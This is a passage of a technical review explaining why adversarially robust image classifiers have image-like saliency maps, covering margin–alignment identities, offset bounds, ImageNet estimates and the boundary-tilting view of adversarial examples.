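# Margin, boundary tilting and gradient–input alignment as explanations of readable saliency maps in robust classifiers

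## Robust classifiers, their gradients and the fact to be explained

An image classifier maps an image's pixel values to a label such as "dog" or "frog". If the classifier is a neural network, we can compute how fast its output changes as each pixel changes, and show the result as a picture. This picture looks mostly like noise for ordinary networks, but like a rough sketch of the image for robust networks, which keep the same label when someone slightly alters the image to fool them. Nothing in the usual training objectives rewards this resemblance, and researchers have offered several explanations of it since 2018. Some use only the geometry of the classifier: the distance from an image to the nearest point with another label, the tilt of the surface that separates the labels, and the behaviour of linear models. Others also need an account of which images are likely to occur.

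### Class scores and saliency maps

An image is a vector $x$ with one coordinate for each pixel and colour channel. A 224 by 224 colour image, a common size in work on the ImageNet collection of photographs, has 150,528 coordinates. The network computes a score $f_i(x)$ for each class $i$, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score. A final softmax step can turn the scores into probabilities, $p_i = e^{f_i}/\sum_j e^{f_j}$, without changing their order.

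*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) motivates the saliency map with a linear model. If the score for class $c$ is $f_c(x) = w_c^\top x + b_c$, the size of each entry of $w_c$ gives the importance of the corresponding pixel for that class. A deep network is highly nonlinear, but its first-order Taylor expansion around a given image is linear, with the gradient $\nabla f_c(x)$ as the weight vector. Simonyan and colleagues computed this gradient with one backward pass, took absolute values and kept the largest across the colour channels, so the brightest pixels are those where a small change would move the score most.

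They expected such pixels to fall on the object, and to a fair extent they do. They used these maps to locate objects in ImageNet photographs, with a network trained only on labels, and reached a 46.4% error rate. The winner of that year's contest, which was also trained on object positions, had 29.9%. So the maps of ordinary networks carry some information about where the object is, but they lack legible detail. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still gives the same definition and warns that raw maps tend to be noisy.

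Many later papers show the gradient of the loss instead of a class score. The usual loss is the cross-entropy $L = -\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. With two classes, a short calculation gives

$$\nabla L = -(1-p_y)\,(\nabla f_y - \nabla f_{\text{other}}),$$

so the loss gradient points along the gradient of the score difference, with the sign reversed and the length scaled by the network's remaining doubt. With many classes it is a weighted mixture of all the score gradients, and the two conventions can produce visibly different pictures.

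### Adversarial perturbations and two kinds of margin

An adversarial perturbation is a change to the image, usually too small for a person to notice, that makes the classifier return a wrong label. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, report an ImageNet classifier whose accuracy drops from 84% to 0% under attack. Researchers usually measure a perturbation's size with the $\ell_2$ norm, which is its Euclidean length, or the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single coordinate. A standard test on ImageNet allows an $\ell_\infty$ change of up to 4/255, less than 2% of the range from black to white.

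The decision boundary is the set of points where the top two scores tie. The input-space margin of an image is its distance to the nearest point with a different label:

$$\rho(x) = \inf\{\|e\| : F(x+e) \neq F(x)\},$$

where $F$ returns the label and the norm is Euclidean unless stated. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, take this distance as their definition of robustness at a point. It makes no reference to the true label, so an image that the network misclassifies also has a margin.

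The score margin is something else: the amount by which the top score leads the runner-up. Take a classifier of a single pixel $x$ between −1 and 1, with its boundary at $x=0$:

- If the lead is $1000x$, then at $x=0.01$ the score margin is 10 and the input-space margin is 0.01.
- If the lead is $0.1x$, then at $x=0.9$ the score margin is 0.09 and the input-space margin is 0.9.

Softmax turns the first lead into a probability above 99.99% and the second into about 52%, yet the near-certain classifier is the fragile one. Multiplying every score by a constant changes the score margin by the same factor but doesn't move the boundary. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) notes that authors use "margin" for the score margin, the distance to the boundary, and distances in a network's hidden layers, so readers have to check which quantity a paper means.

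The score margin is easy to read off, but the input-space margin of a deep network is generally intractable to compute. In *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018) approximate the input-space margin by linearising the scores. If $g$ is the lead of the top class over a rival, they replace $g$ with its tangent at $x$. Any step $e$ that brings the tangent to zero must satisfy $\langle e, \nabla g(x)\rangle = -g(x)$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its length is at least $|g(x)|/\|\nabla g(x)\|$, and a step parallel to the gradient attains this bound. The linearised margin is the smallest such ratio of score lead to gradient norm over all rivals. In the one-pixel example it gives the correct value, 10/1000 = 0.01.

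### Why ReLU networks are affine on pieces

That formula can be trusted only as far as the tangent stays accurate, and in a ReLU network the tangent is exact within a region that can be described explicitly. A ReLU unit outputs $\max(0,t)$, so it either passes its input on or returns zero. In *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018) show that once the pattern of units that pass and units that return zero is fixed, every layer is a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector. The layers then combine into one such step, and the scores are $Vx + a$ for a single matrix $V$ and vector $a$. The inputs that share an on–off pattern form a convex polytope, which is the intersection of one half-space for each hidden unit. Within a polytope, the saliency map of class $c$ is the same everywhere because it is the row of $V$ for that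 class. The corresponding entry of $a$ is the offset term, the part of the score that remains after subtracting the inner product of image and gradient.

Croce and colleagues prove that the linearised margin equals the true margin if the nearest tie in the affine formula is closer to the image than the nearest face of its polytope. Otherwise, the distance to that face is only a lower bound on the true margin. In normally trained networks, the polytopes are small and the image is usually closer to a face than to the decision boundary, so the theorem seldom guarantees equality. Even so, Etmann and colleagues found that the linearised margin correlated closely with the smallest perturbation a strong attack could find, on 1,000 validation images each from ImageNet and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Many recent vision transformers use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU, so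 the affine formula is only approximate for them.

### Two ways of making a network robust

Adversarial training is the standard method. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, pose it as one optimisation nested inside another:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner problem is to find the perturbation $\delta$, no larger than $\varepsilon$, that raises the network's loss most. The training program solves it approximately by projected gradient descent. It moves the image a little in the direction that raises the loss, brings it back within the limit if it has gone outside, and repeats. The outer problem is ordinary training on the perturbed images. The direction of each inner step comes from the loss gradient with respect to the image, which is what a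 saliency map of the loss displays. The networks that Mądry and colleagues trained kept 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, under the strongest attacks they tried.

The other method leaves the images alone and penalises the gradient:

$$L(\theta,x,y) + \lambda\,\|\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\|^2.$$

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, trace the input-gradient penalty to Drucker and Le Cun, who introduced it in 1992 as "double backpropagation" because training has to differentiate through a gradient. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) describes it as a quadratic penalty on the model's saliency map. The penalty is related to adversarial training because, to first order, the worst perturbation of Euclidean length $\varepsilon$ at $x$ raises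 the loss by $\varepsilon\|\nabla_x L\|$. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient replaces the Euclidean norm.

The approximation can fail, as the two-class formula for the loss gradient shows. On a correctly classified image, the factor $1-p_y$ shrinks exponentially as the scores grow, so a network can in principle bring the penalty close to zero by scaling up its scores without moving the boundary. A small loss gradient is therefore weak evidence of a large input-space margin, and only an attack can show whether the margin is large.

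Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran such attacks using AutoAttack, a demanding suite. With the $\ell_1$ version of the penalty, a vision transformer kept 51.6% accuracy on ImageNet at a budget of 4/255, against 56.1% for adversarial training, while using about 60% of the compute. The result depended on the activation function. In a ResNet-50 (a standard convolutional network) with smooth units instead of ReLUs, the penalty worked about as well as adversarial training. With ReLUs, clean accuracy fell sharply and robustness barely improved. A likely reason is that a penalty at the image controls the slope only on the small polytope containing that image, not on neighbouring ones. The failure concerns penalties strong enough to compete with adversarial training at that budget, since Etmann and colleagues obtained ReLU networks with different degrees of robustness by varying $\lambda$.

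### The observation

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues used standard and adversarial training, the latter with $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ budgets, to train networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a reduced ImageNet of broad animal classes. They plotted the gradient of the loss with respect to the input for individual images. They saw no coherent pattern in the standard networks' gradients, but the robust networks' gradients followed perceptually relevant features of the image, especially edges. They only rescaled the values and clipped the extremes for display, whereas earlier researchers had needed elaborate processing to make gradients legible.

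In a second experiment in the same paper, Tsipras and colleagues followed the gradient from a test image, searching for the image of highest loss within a perturbation budget much larger than the one used in training. With ordinary networks, the result was a noisy copy of the original, while with robust networks it was an image that a person could often take for a member of another class.

Their own explanation was that people ignore small perturbations, so a network trained to ignore them will come closer to human vision. That gives some reason to expect a general likeness to human perception, but it does not explain why the gradient at a particular photograph should trace the outlines in that photograph. They called the experiments "only exploratory" and asked for a deeper investigation.

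The early evidence was mostly visual, as the review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) pointed out. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) later measured gradients on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for networks trained with a range of $\ell_\infty$ budgets, in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*. Robust training lowered the average $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient and raised the share of its entries close to zero. Even small budgets had this effect while accuracy on clean images barely changed, so a loss of accuracy alone does not explain the change in the gradient.

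Readable gradients also appear without adversarial training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained networks with the gradient penalty and no perturbed images, and the gradients of these networks look much like those of adversarially trained ones. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, cite the same finding for randomised smoothing, which averages a classifier's output over noisy copies of the image. An explanation that depends on the details of the inner maximisation in adversarial training would not cover these cases.

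### What "interpretable" has meant

Papers often describe the maps of robust networks as more interpretable, which can mean at least three things. The first is that the map resembles the image. Etmann and colleagues measure this by the alignment $\alpha(x)$, the length of the image's projection onto the gradient direction. The second is that the map highlights only what decides the class. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) tests this claim by checking whether the pixels a gradient ranks highest are more useful for classification than those it ranks lowest, and robust networks do considerably better than ordinary ones. The third is faithfulness, meaning that the map correctly describes how the network reaches its output. Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, warn that a gradient that is meaningful to a person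 may not describe the network accurately.

A map can have one of these properties without the others. The background pixels of an MNIST digit are zero, so the gradient there contributes nothing to its inner product with the image. Yet an empty patch may distinguish a 3 from an 8, and a map that marks the patch is informative without resembling the digit. Faithfulness is even more clearly separate from the other two. The noisy gradient of an ordinary network is as exact a derivative as the cleaner gradient of a robust one, so a noisy map may accurately show a noisy local response. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, also ask for stability, and find that adversarial training gives maps that are sharper but sometimes brittle.

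The geometric explanations address resemblance first of all. Whether they say anything about the other two claims depends on further argument.

### The question

The rival explanations use three more terms. Researchers commonly assume that natural images lie near a low-dimensional surface in the space of possible pixel values, called the data manifold. The tangent space at an image is the set of directions along that surface at that point. The score of the data distribution is $\nabla_x \log p(x)$, which points in the direction in which images become more probable fastest. It is unrelated to class scores.

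Srinivas and colleagues observe that the gradients of robust classifiers resemble the score estimated by diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. They attribute this to the classifiers being less sensitive to changes that move an image off the data manifold. On their view, a readable gradient reflects the structure of images. On the geometric view, a network whose decision boundary lies far from the data must have gradients of roughly this kind, whatever the data are. Both sides accept that the training images shape the boundary. They disagree about whether the boundary and its distance from each image are enough to explain why robust networks have gradients that look like their inputs, or whether the explanation also needs the distribution of images.

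## The margin view: a larger distance to the boundary turns the gradient towards the image

Etmann and colleagues gave the simplest geometric explanation of the image-like gradient, which is that it comes with a larger margin. This has a short proof for a linear classifier without a bias. Most of their theory works out how much of the result still holds for classifiers with biases, several classes and ReLU layers.

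### Margin and alignment in a linear classifier

Let the classifier return the sign of the score $\langle x,z\rangle$, where $z$ is a fixed weight vector. The gradient of the score is $z$ at every input, so $z$ is also the saliency map. A linear score is its own tangent, so the linearised margin is exact here. Dividing the size of the score by the norm of its gradient gives

$$\rho(x) = \frac{|\langle x,z\rangle|}{\|z\|} = \|x\|\,|\cos\delta|,$$

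where $\delta$ is the angle between the image and the weight vector.

The fraction in the middle is also the alignment $\alpha(x)$. Margin and alignment are the same number here, and the only way to raise the margin at a given image is to turn the gradient towards the image or directly away from it. (A gradient pointing directly away would look like a photographic negative, and the absolute value counts it as equally aligned.)

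For example, the two-pixel image $x=(3,4)$ has length 5. With the weight vector $(3,4)$, the score is 25 and the margin is $25/5=5$. With the weight vector $(-3.7,\,3.4)$, the score is 2.5, which gives the same label, but the margin is $2.5/5.02$, or about 0.5. The nearest boundary point is then roughly $(3.37,\,3.66)$, which differs only slightly from the image. Displayed as a picture, the robust weight vector is the image itself, while the fragile one shows a strong contrast between two pixels that are almost equally bright in the image.

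No weight vector gives a margin above 5 at this image, because the boundary of a bias-free linear classifier always passes through the origin. The margin is largest when $z$ is proportional to $x$. Radar and sonar engineers call this choice a matched filter, and *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) extends the comparison to neural networks.

### What a bias changes

With a bias $b$ the score becomes $\langle x,z\rangle+b$, and the boundary no longer has to pass through the origin. The distance to it is $|\langle x,z\rangle+b|/\|z\|$, a formula that also underlies the attack of Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*. The alignment is still $|\langle x,z\rangle|/\|z\|$, since the bias has no effect on the gradient. The two numbers now differ by up to $|b|/\|z\|$:

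$$\rho(x) \le \alpha(x) + \frac{|b|}{\|z\|}.$$

That gap can be nearly the whole margin, so a classifier can be robust at an image even though its saliency map looks nothing like the image. For example, adding a bias of 22.5 to the classifier with the fragile weight vector $(-3.7,\,3.4)$ raises its score at $(3,4)$ to 25 and its margin to about 4.98, almost as good as the matched filter's, while the alignment stays at 0.5.

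Etmann and colleagues also give an exact version, in which the margin at $x$ equals the alignment at $\xi$, the point reached by moving $x$ a distance $b/\|z\|$ along the unit vector $z/\|z\|$. In the example, $\xi$ is about $(-0.3,\,7.0)$. This equality relates the gradient to $\xi$ rather than to $x$, the image the classifier received.

### Many classes

A classifier with many classes changes its label when any rival overtakes the top class. For linear scores, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe the region with one label as a polyhedron with at most one face per rival, and the margin is the distance to the nearest face. Write $m = f_i - f_j$ for the lead of the top class $i$ over the rival $j$ whose face is nearest, and $u=\nabla m(x)$ for the gradient of that lead. Etmann and colleagues call the projection of the image onto this direction the binarised alignment:

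$$\alpha^\dagger(x) = \frac{|\langle x,u\rangle|}{\|u\|}.$$

For linear scores without biases, $\rho(x)=\alpha^\dagger(x)$. The ordinary alignment $\alpha(x)$ uses the gradient of the top score alone, which is what most published saliency maps show. The margin doesn't limit how far this gradient can differ from the one used in $\alpha^\dagger(x)$. Adding the same vector to the weights of every class changes every class's saliency map but no labels. Suppose two classes have weights $(3,4)$ and $(0,0)$, so the margin at $x=(3,4)$ is 5. Adding $(-40,\,30)$ to both leaves the lead and the margin unchanged, but the top class now has the weight vector $(-37,\,34)$, which points in the same direction as the fragile vector above. Its alignment with the image is 0.5.

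The theory therefore concerns the difference between the top class's score and its closest rival's. It applies to a saliency map of the top score alone only if training happens to keep the gradient of that score close to the gradient of the difference.

### ReLU networks without biases

The identity requires only that the score be positively one-homogeneous, meaning that $f(ax)=af(x)$ for every $a>0$, so the score need not be linear. A ReLU network without biases has this property because each layer multiplies by a matrix and sets negative values to zero, and scaling the input to either step by a positive factor scales its output by the same factor. Halving the brightness of the image therefore halves every score and does not change the predicted label.

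Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions then gives the score from the gradient. Differentiating both sides of $f(ax)=af(x)$ with respect to $a$ and setting $a=1$ yields

$$\langle x,\nabla f(x)\rangle = f(x).$$

One use of this equation is to assign credit to pixels. If we multiply each pixel by its entry in the gradient, the products add up exactly to the score. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) proves that for such networks this product satisfies several formal requirements for an attribution method that it generally fails for other networks.

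Applied to the lead $m$, Euler's theorem turns the linearised margin into the binarised alignment:

$$\tilde\rho(x) = \frac{m(x)}{\|u\|} = \frac{\langle x,u\rangle}{\|u\|} = \alpha^\dagger(x).$$

Here $\tilde\rho$ is the linearised margin, with $j$ now the rival that gives the smallest ratio.

The most persuasive argument for the margin view starts by splitting the gradient $u$ into a part along the image and a part perpendicular to it. By Euler's theorem, the part along the image has length $m(x)/\|x\|$. If robust training keeps the lead $m(x)$ and lowers the gradient's norm, it must therefore shorten the perpendicular part. Noise unrelated to the image lies almost entirely in that part, so it should fade while the part along the image stays. The argument requires no assumption about which images are likely to occur, and it applies equally to adversarial training, gradient penalties and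 any other method that enlarges the linearised margin.

Gradients shrink in practice. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared public ImageNet networks of the same architecture and found that the average $\ell_1$ norm of the loss gradient was about 3,900 in an ordinary vision transformer and 37 in an adversarially trained one. The margin need not be a hundred times larger, because it also depends on the top class's lead over the runner-up, and the loss gradient also depends on how much probability the network gives to the wrong classes.

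### The offset term and the bounds

Most image classifiers do have biases. Etmann and colleagues handle them with a decomposition theorem, their Theorem 1. If we scale the image and all the biases by the same factor, the scores of a ReLU network scale by that factor too, so the score is homogeneous in the image and the biases together. Euler's theorem, applied to both at once, gives

$$f_i(x) = \langle x,\nabla_x f_i(x)\rangle + \sum_k b_k\,\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial b_k}(x).$$

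The sum is the offset term, which is constant on each linear piece of the network. The theorem holds for networks with skip connections, pooling and batch normalisation (a layer that recentres and rescales intermediate values) if the biases include the running means that batch normalisation stores.

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) derives the same decomposition but treats the offset as part of the explanation, displaying the bias contributions alongside the input gradient. It also covers activation functions other than ReLU by counting any part of the score that the input gradient does not account for as an "implicit bias". In practical networks these implicit biases were often much larger than the explicit bias parameters, so a network with few, small bias parameters can still have a large offset.

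Let $\beta$ be the offset of the lead, that is, the top class's offset minus the rival's. Let $v=\nabla f_i(x)$ be the gradient of the top score, and let a hat mark a vector scaled to length one. The linearised margin is then exactly

$$\tilde\rho(x) = \Big|\langle x,\hat u\rangle + \frac{\beta}{\|u\|}\Big|,$$

and Theorem 2 follows by splitting up the right-hand side:

$$\tilde\rho(x) \;\le\; \alpha^\dagger(x) + \frac{|\beta|}{\|u\|} \;\le\; \alpha(x) + \|x\|\,\|\hat u-\hat v\| + \frac{|\beta|}{\|u\|}.$$

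The error term $|\beta|/\|u\|$ expresses the offset as the distance one must move along the gradient to change the lead by $\beta$. The other error term, $\|x\|\,\|\hat u-\hat v\|$, comes from replacing the gradient of the lead with the gradient of the top score. It is zero if the two gradients point the same way and grows with the angle between them.

Theorem 3 removes the offset by moving the image, as in the two-pixel example. The shifted image is $\xi = x + (\beta/\|u\|)\,\hat u$, one gradient step that raises or lowers the lead, depending on the sign of $\beta$. If $w=\nabla f_i(\xi)$ is the gradient of the top score there, then

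$$\tilde\rho(x) \le |\langle \xi,\hat w\rangle| + \|\xi\|\,\|\hat u-\hat w\|.$$

If the network gives $\xi$ the same label as $x$, the term $|\langle \xi,\hat w\rangle|$ is the alignment at $\xi$. The remaining error comes from replacing the lead with a single score and the gradient at $x$ with the gradient at $\xi$, since $\xi$ may lie on a different linear piece. The bound is informative only when $\xi$ is close to $x$ and the gradients at the two points nearly agree.

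### When the bounds force alignment

All these results are upper bounds on the margin. To explain readable gradients, the argument needs a lower bound on the alignment, and rearranging Theorem 2 supplies one:

$$\alpha^\dagger(x) \ge \tilde\rho(x) - \frac{|\beta|}{\|u\|}.$$

A large margin guarantees alignment only when the offset, measured as a distance, is small compared with the margin. Otherwise the right-hand side of the inequality can be zero or negative, which allows the gradient to be perpendicular to the image. The two-pixel classifier with a bias of 22.5 has a margin of 4.98 and an offset distance of 4.48. Its alignment is 0.5, exactly the difference between the two, so it meets the bound with equality. The theory does not require a trained network's offset to be small, and in the measurements of Etmann and colleagues it was sometimes a large part of the lead.

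The step to the ordinary alignment $\alpha$ is much weaker. Take an image of norm 150 and a linearised margin of 3, plausible values for ImageNet. If the gradient of the lead and the gradient of the top score are 10 degrees apart, the error term $\|x\|\,\|\hat u-\hat v\|$ is about 26, nearly nine times the margin. Even with no offset, the bound constrains $\alpha$ only if the angle is below about 1.1 degrees. Etmann and colleagues attribute this weakness to the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which gives a very loose bound when image and gradient are almost perpendicular. They present the inequalities as an account of how alignment and margin can diverge, which fairly describes what the theorems establish.

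The linearised margin can also differ from the true one, and even a homogeneous lead can have a large margin and a poorly aligned gradient. In polar coordinates on the plane, the lead $r\,(2+\sin 100\theta)$ is positive everywhere except at the origin, so no perturbation can change the label. Euler's theorem holds, but at $\theta=0$ the gradient has a component of 2 along the input and a component of 100 perpendicular to it, which comes from the sine term. The linearised margin is therefore only 2% of the input's length.

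In *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) found a milder form of this in a 12-layer network with smooth activation functions, trained to tell ships from planes. They searched directly for the closest boundary point and compared its distance with the linearised margin. The linearised margin underestimated the distance by a factor of about 2 for images very near the boundary, and sometimes by a factor of 20 or more for images further away. These factors may not hold for large image classifiers, because the inputs were 200 wavelet coefficients per image instead of pixels. Etmann and colleagues found much closer agreement in ReLU networks. But where such a gap exists, a network can be more robust than we would predict from its alignment.

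### The size of the effect on ImageNet

When the identity does hold, it also predicts how large the alignment should be. Dividing by the norm of the image gives the cosine alignment:

$$|\cos\delta| = \frac{\rho(x)}{\|x\|}.$$

The calculation below uses published margins, not measured gradients. It assumes that the offset is negligible, that the linearised margin equals the true one, and that the gradient is taken of the predicted class's lead in score over its closest rival. It also assumes that pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1, a convention that affects the cosine.

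A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 coordinates, and the square root of that number is 388. The norm of the image is this square root times the root-mean-square pixel value, so it is between 100 and 200 if that value is between about 0.26, for a dark photograph, and 0.52.

The obvious reference for the margin is a pretrained ResNet-50 from MadryLab's *robustness* software library (2019), trained against $\ell_2$ perturbations of length 3. It classifies 57.9% of ImageNet validation images correctly, and 35.2% when attacked with perturbations of that length. About 61% of the correctly classified images therefore withstand the attack, so their median margin by this test is above 3, which makes 3 a reasonable, somewhat low estimate of a typical margin. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reports a much lower median, 0.80 to 0.85 with its strongest attacks, for an $\ell_2$-trained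 ResNet-50 from the same library. Its median is lower mainly because it includes misclassified images and counts their distance as zero.

A margin of 3 and a norm of 100 to 200 give a cosine of 0.015 to 0.03. The robust network's gradient is therefore nearly perpendicular to the image, at an angle of about 88 to 89 degrees. A random direction in 150,528 dimensions has a typical cosine of $1/388$, or about 0.003, so the gradient is still roughly six to twelve times as aligned with the image as a random direction would be.

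Ordinary networks come out at chance level or below. The library's standard ResNet-50 falls from 76.1% accuracy to 3.4% under perturbations of length 0.5, and the median distance in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* is about 0.10, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.0005 to 0.001. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had already measured the ratio of margin to image norm directly, since they used it as their definition of robustness. Their method steps to the nearest boundary of the linearised classifier, linearises again at the new point, and repeats until the label changes. Their networks date from 2015 or earlier and had no defences, but the comparison across datasets is still useful:

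| Images | Coordinates | Typical cosine of a random direction | Margin divided by image norm (Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.036 | 0.11 to 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.018 | 0.023 to 0.030 |
| ImageNet | about 150,000 | 0.0026 | 0.0019 to 0.0027 |

*An Estimator for the Sensitivity to Perturbations of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) found an average of the same order, about 0.001, for two other early ImageNet networks, with values for single images as low as $10^{-8}$. The identity implies an alignment well above chance on small digits even for undefended networks, but on photographs only after training has made the margin several times larger.

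More robustness could not bring the cosine close to one either. For an image with a norm of 150, even a cosine of 0.5 requires a margin of 75. Two images with different labels cannot both have margins greater than half the distance between them. Two unrelated photographs with typical contrast (a standard deviation of 0.25 per coordinate) are about 137 apart, so their margins cannot both exceed about 69.

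### Alignment and resemblance

A cosine of 0.015 to 0.03 means that the component along the image is 0.02% to 0.09% of the gradient's squared length. If the rest were random noise, nobody would see the image in the gradient. The gradients of robust networks are readable at a glance, so the component that the theory describes cannot be what makes them readable.

Etmann and colleagues argue that alignment rises when the informative parts of an image reappear in the saliency map. Explaining legible maps requires the converse, that raising alignment makes these parts reappear, which is false in general. A uniform grey rectangle shows nothing of a photograph's content but can still have a high cosine with it. If the photograph has a mean pixel value of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.25, the cosine is 0.87, because most of the photograph's squared length comes from its average brightness.

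Conversely, a recognisable picture of a scene can have zero alignment with the original image, as measured by $\alpha$. For example, if we replace each pixel with its right-hand neighbour minus its left-hand neighbour, treating the left and right borders as joined, the result looks like a relief of the scene with all its vertical edges visible. In the inner product of this picture with the original, each product of two neighbouring pixels occurs once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum is zero.

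Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues observe that the gradients of robust networks concentrate on the edges in the image, so they look more like a relief than the photograph itself. Such a gradient can strongly resemble the image even if its cosine similarity with the raw pixels is tiny. The tiny cosine therefore doesn't contradict the observation that robust gradients look like their images, but it is evidence against alignment as the reason.

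The margin view explains a real change. In a network with a small offset, a larger linearised margin requires a shorter perpendicular component relative to the lead, regardless of the data or training method. But the identity holds just as exactly for a fragile bias-free network with a noisy gradient, and it constrains only the length of the perpendicular component, not its pattern. At a margin of 3, that component is still 33 to 67 times as long as the component along the image, and it contains nearly everything that a person recognises in the map.

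## The boundary-tilting view: robust training removes tilt along directions in which the data hardly vary

The margin identity doesn't explain the pattern of the gradient, but an older idea addresses it. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, proposed that a decision boundary can tilt along directions in which the data hardly vary. The tilt barely reduces accuracy, but it brings the boundary close to the images and fills the gradient with patterns that real images barely contain. If robust training removes the tilt, it should also remove this noise from the gradient. Tanay and Griffin wanted to explain adversarial examples, and Kim, Seo and Jeon connected the idea to saliency maps three years later.

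### Why linearity is not enough

In 2016 the accepted explanation of adversarial examples was that networks are too linear, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Shifting each of an image's $n$ pixels by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises a linear score $w^\top x$ increases the score by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average absolute weight. This increase grows with $n$ while the change to each pixel stays at $\varepsilon$, so in a high-dimensional problem many invisible changes add up to a large change in the score.

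Tanay and Griffin replied that the score also grows in proportion to $n$ if the weights and pixels keep the same distribution, so the relative change stays constant. To check this, they enlarged the 3s and 7s of MNIST from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 by interpolation and added a little noise at both sizes. They trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), which looks for a separating plane far from the training points, on each version. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%, and their weight vectors looked alike. Causing 99% of the test digits to be misclassified required perturbations of length 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one, or about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so a fiftyfold increase in dimension had not made the classifier more fragile. Interpolated pixels mostly repeat existing information, so the experiment only rules out the number of coordinates as a cause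 in itself.

They also built a high-dimensional linear problem with no adversarial examples. Each image is 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. An SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class put almost no weight on the left half and equal weight on every pixel of the right half. Moving a black-sided image along the SVM's gradient turns its right half grey and then white, which produces a genuine member of the other class. Every image is about 35 from the boundary ($0.5\times\sqrt{5000}$), although the classifier is linear and has 10,000 inputs.

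The MNIST classifiers were weak evidence for the linear explanation. The perturbations that make them misclassify digits are plainly visible and look roughly like the average 3 minus the average 7, whereas deep networks on ImageNet fail under faint, high-frequency noise. Linearity alone does not predict this difference.

### Mirror images and the deviation angle

Let a linear classifier have a weight vector $c$ of length one and a bias $c_0$, so that $d(x)=\langle x,c\rangle+c_0$ is the signed distance from $x$ to the boundary. The nearest image with exactly the opposite score is the mirror image

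$$m(x) = x - 2\,d(x)\,c.$$

Tanay and Griffin's condition for having no adversarial examples is that mirroring turns each class exactly into the other. The half-noise classes satisfy it, since mirroring a black-sided image gives a white-sided one. Real classes almost never do, so Tanay and Griffin also defined a degree of failure, the adversarial strength. With $i$ and $j$ as the means of the two classes, it is

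$$s = \arctan\frac{\|j-m(i)\|}{\|i-m(i)\|}.$$

The strength is an angle, and it is near zero when the mirror image of one class mean lies close to the other class mean. It approaches a right angle when the mirror image hardly differs from the original mean, which is the case that makes adversarial examples impressive.

This formula reduces to a single angle when the boundary passes through the midpoint between the means. Let the means be $2R$ apart. Mirroring keeps $i$ at distance $R$ from the midpoint, so $i$, $j$ and $m(i)$ all lie on a circle, with $i$ and $j$ at opposite ends of a diameter. The triangle they form has a right angle at $m(i)$, and its two shorter sides are $2R\cos\delta$ and $2R\sin\delta$. Here $\delta$ is the deviation angle, the angle between $c$ and the difference of the class means. The ratio in the formula is therefore $\tan\delta$, and the adversarial strength equals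 $\delta$. The nearest-centroid classifier, whose weight vector is the difference of the means, has a strength of zero. (A boundary that passes closer to one mean makes that class more vulnerable than the other.)

The same angle determines the average margin. In a follow-up, Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, showed that for two classes of equal size the average distance to the boundary, counting misclassified images as negative, is

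$$\bar d = \tfrac12\,\|j-i\|\cos\delta.$$

This has the same form as the margin identity $\rho(x)=\|x\|\,|\cos\delta|$ of a bias-free linear classifier, where $\delta$ is the angle between the weight vector and a single image. Here, half the difference between the class means replaces the image. A larger average margin therefore aligns the gradient more closely with the difference between a typical member of one class and a typical member of the other. For 3s and 7s, this difference is a legible picture, but a linear classifier shows the same picture for every input digit.

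### How a boundary can tilt without changing labels

Suppose the data have variance $v$ along a direction that separates the classes and variance $v_z$ along a perpendicular direction $z$. Let $\theta$ be the angle by which the weight vector leans from the useful direction towards $z$. If the data follow a normal distribution in this plane, centred on the boundary, then tilting from $\theta_1$ to $\theta_2$ changes the following share of the labels:

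$$\frac1\pi\left[\arctan\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{v_z}{v}}\,\tan\theta_2\right)-\arctan\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{v_z}{v}}\,\tan\theta_1\right)\right].$$

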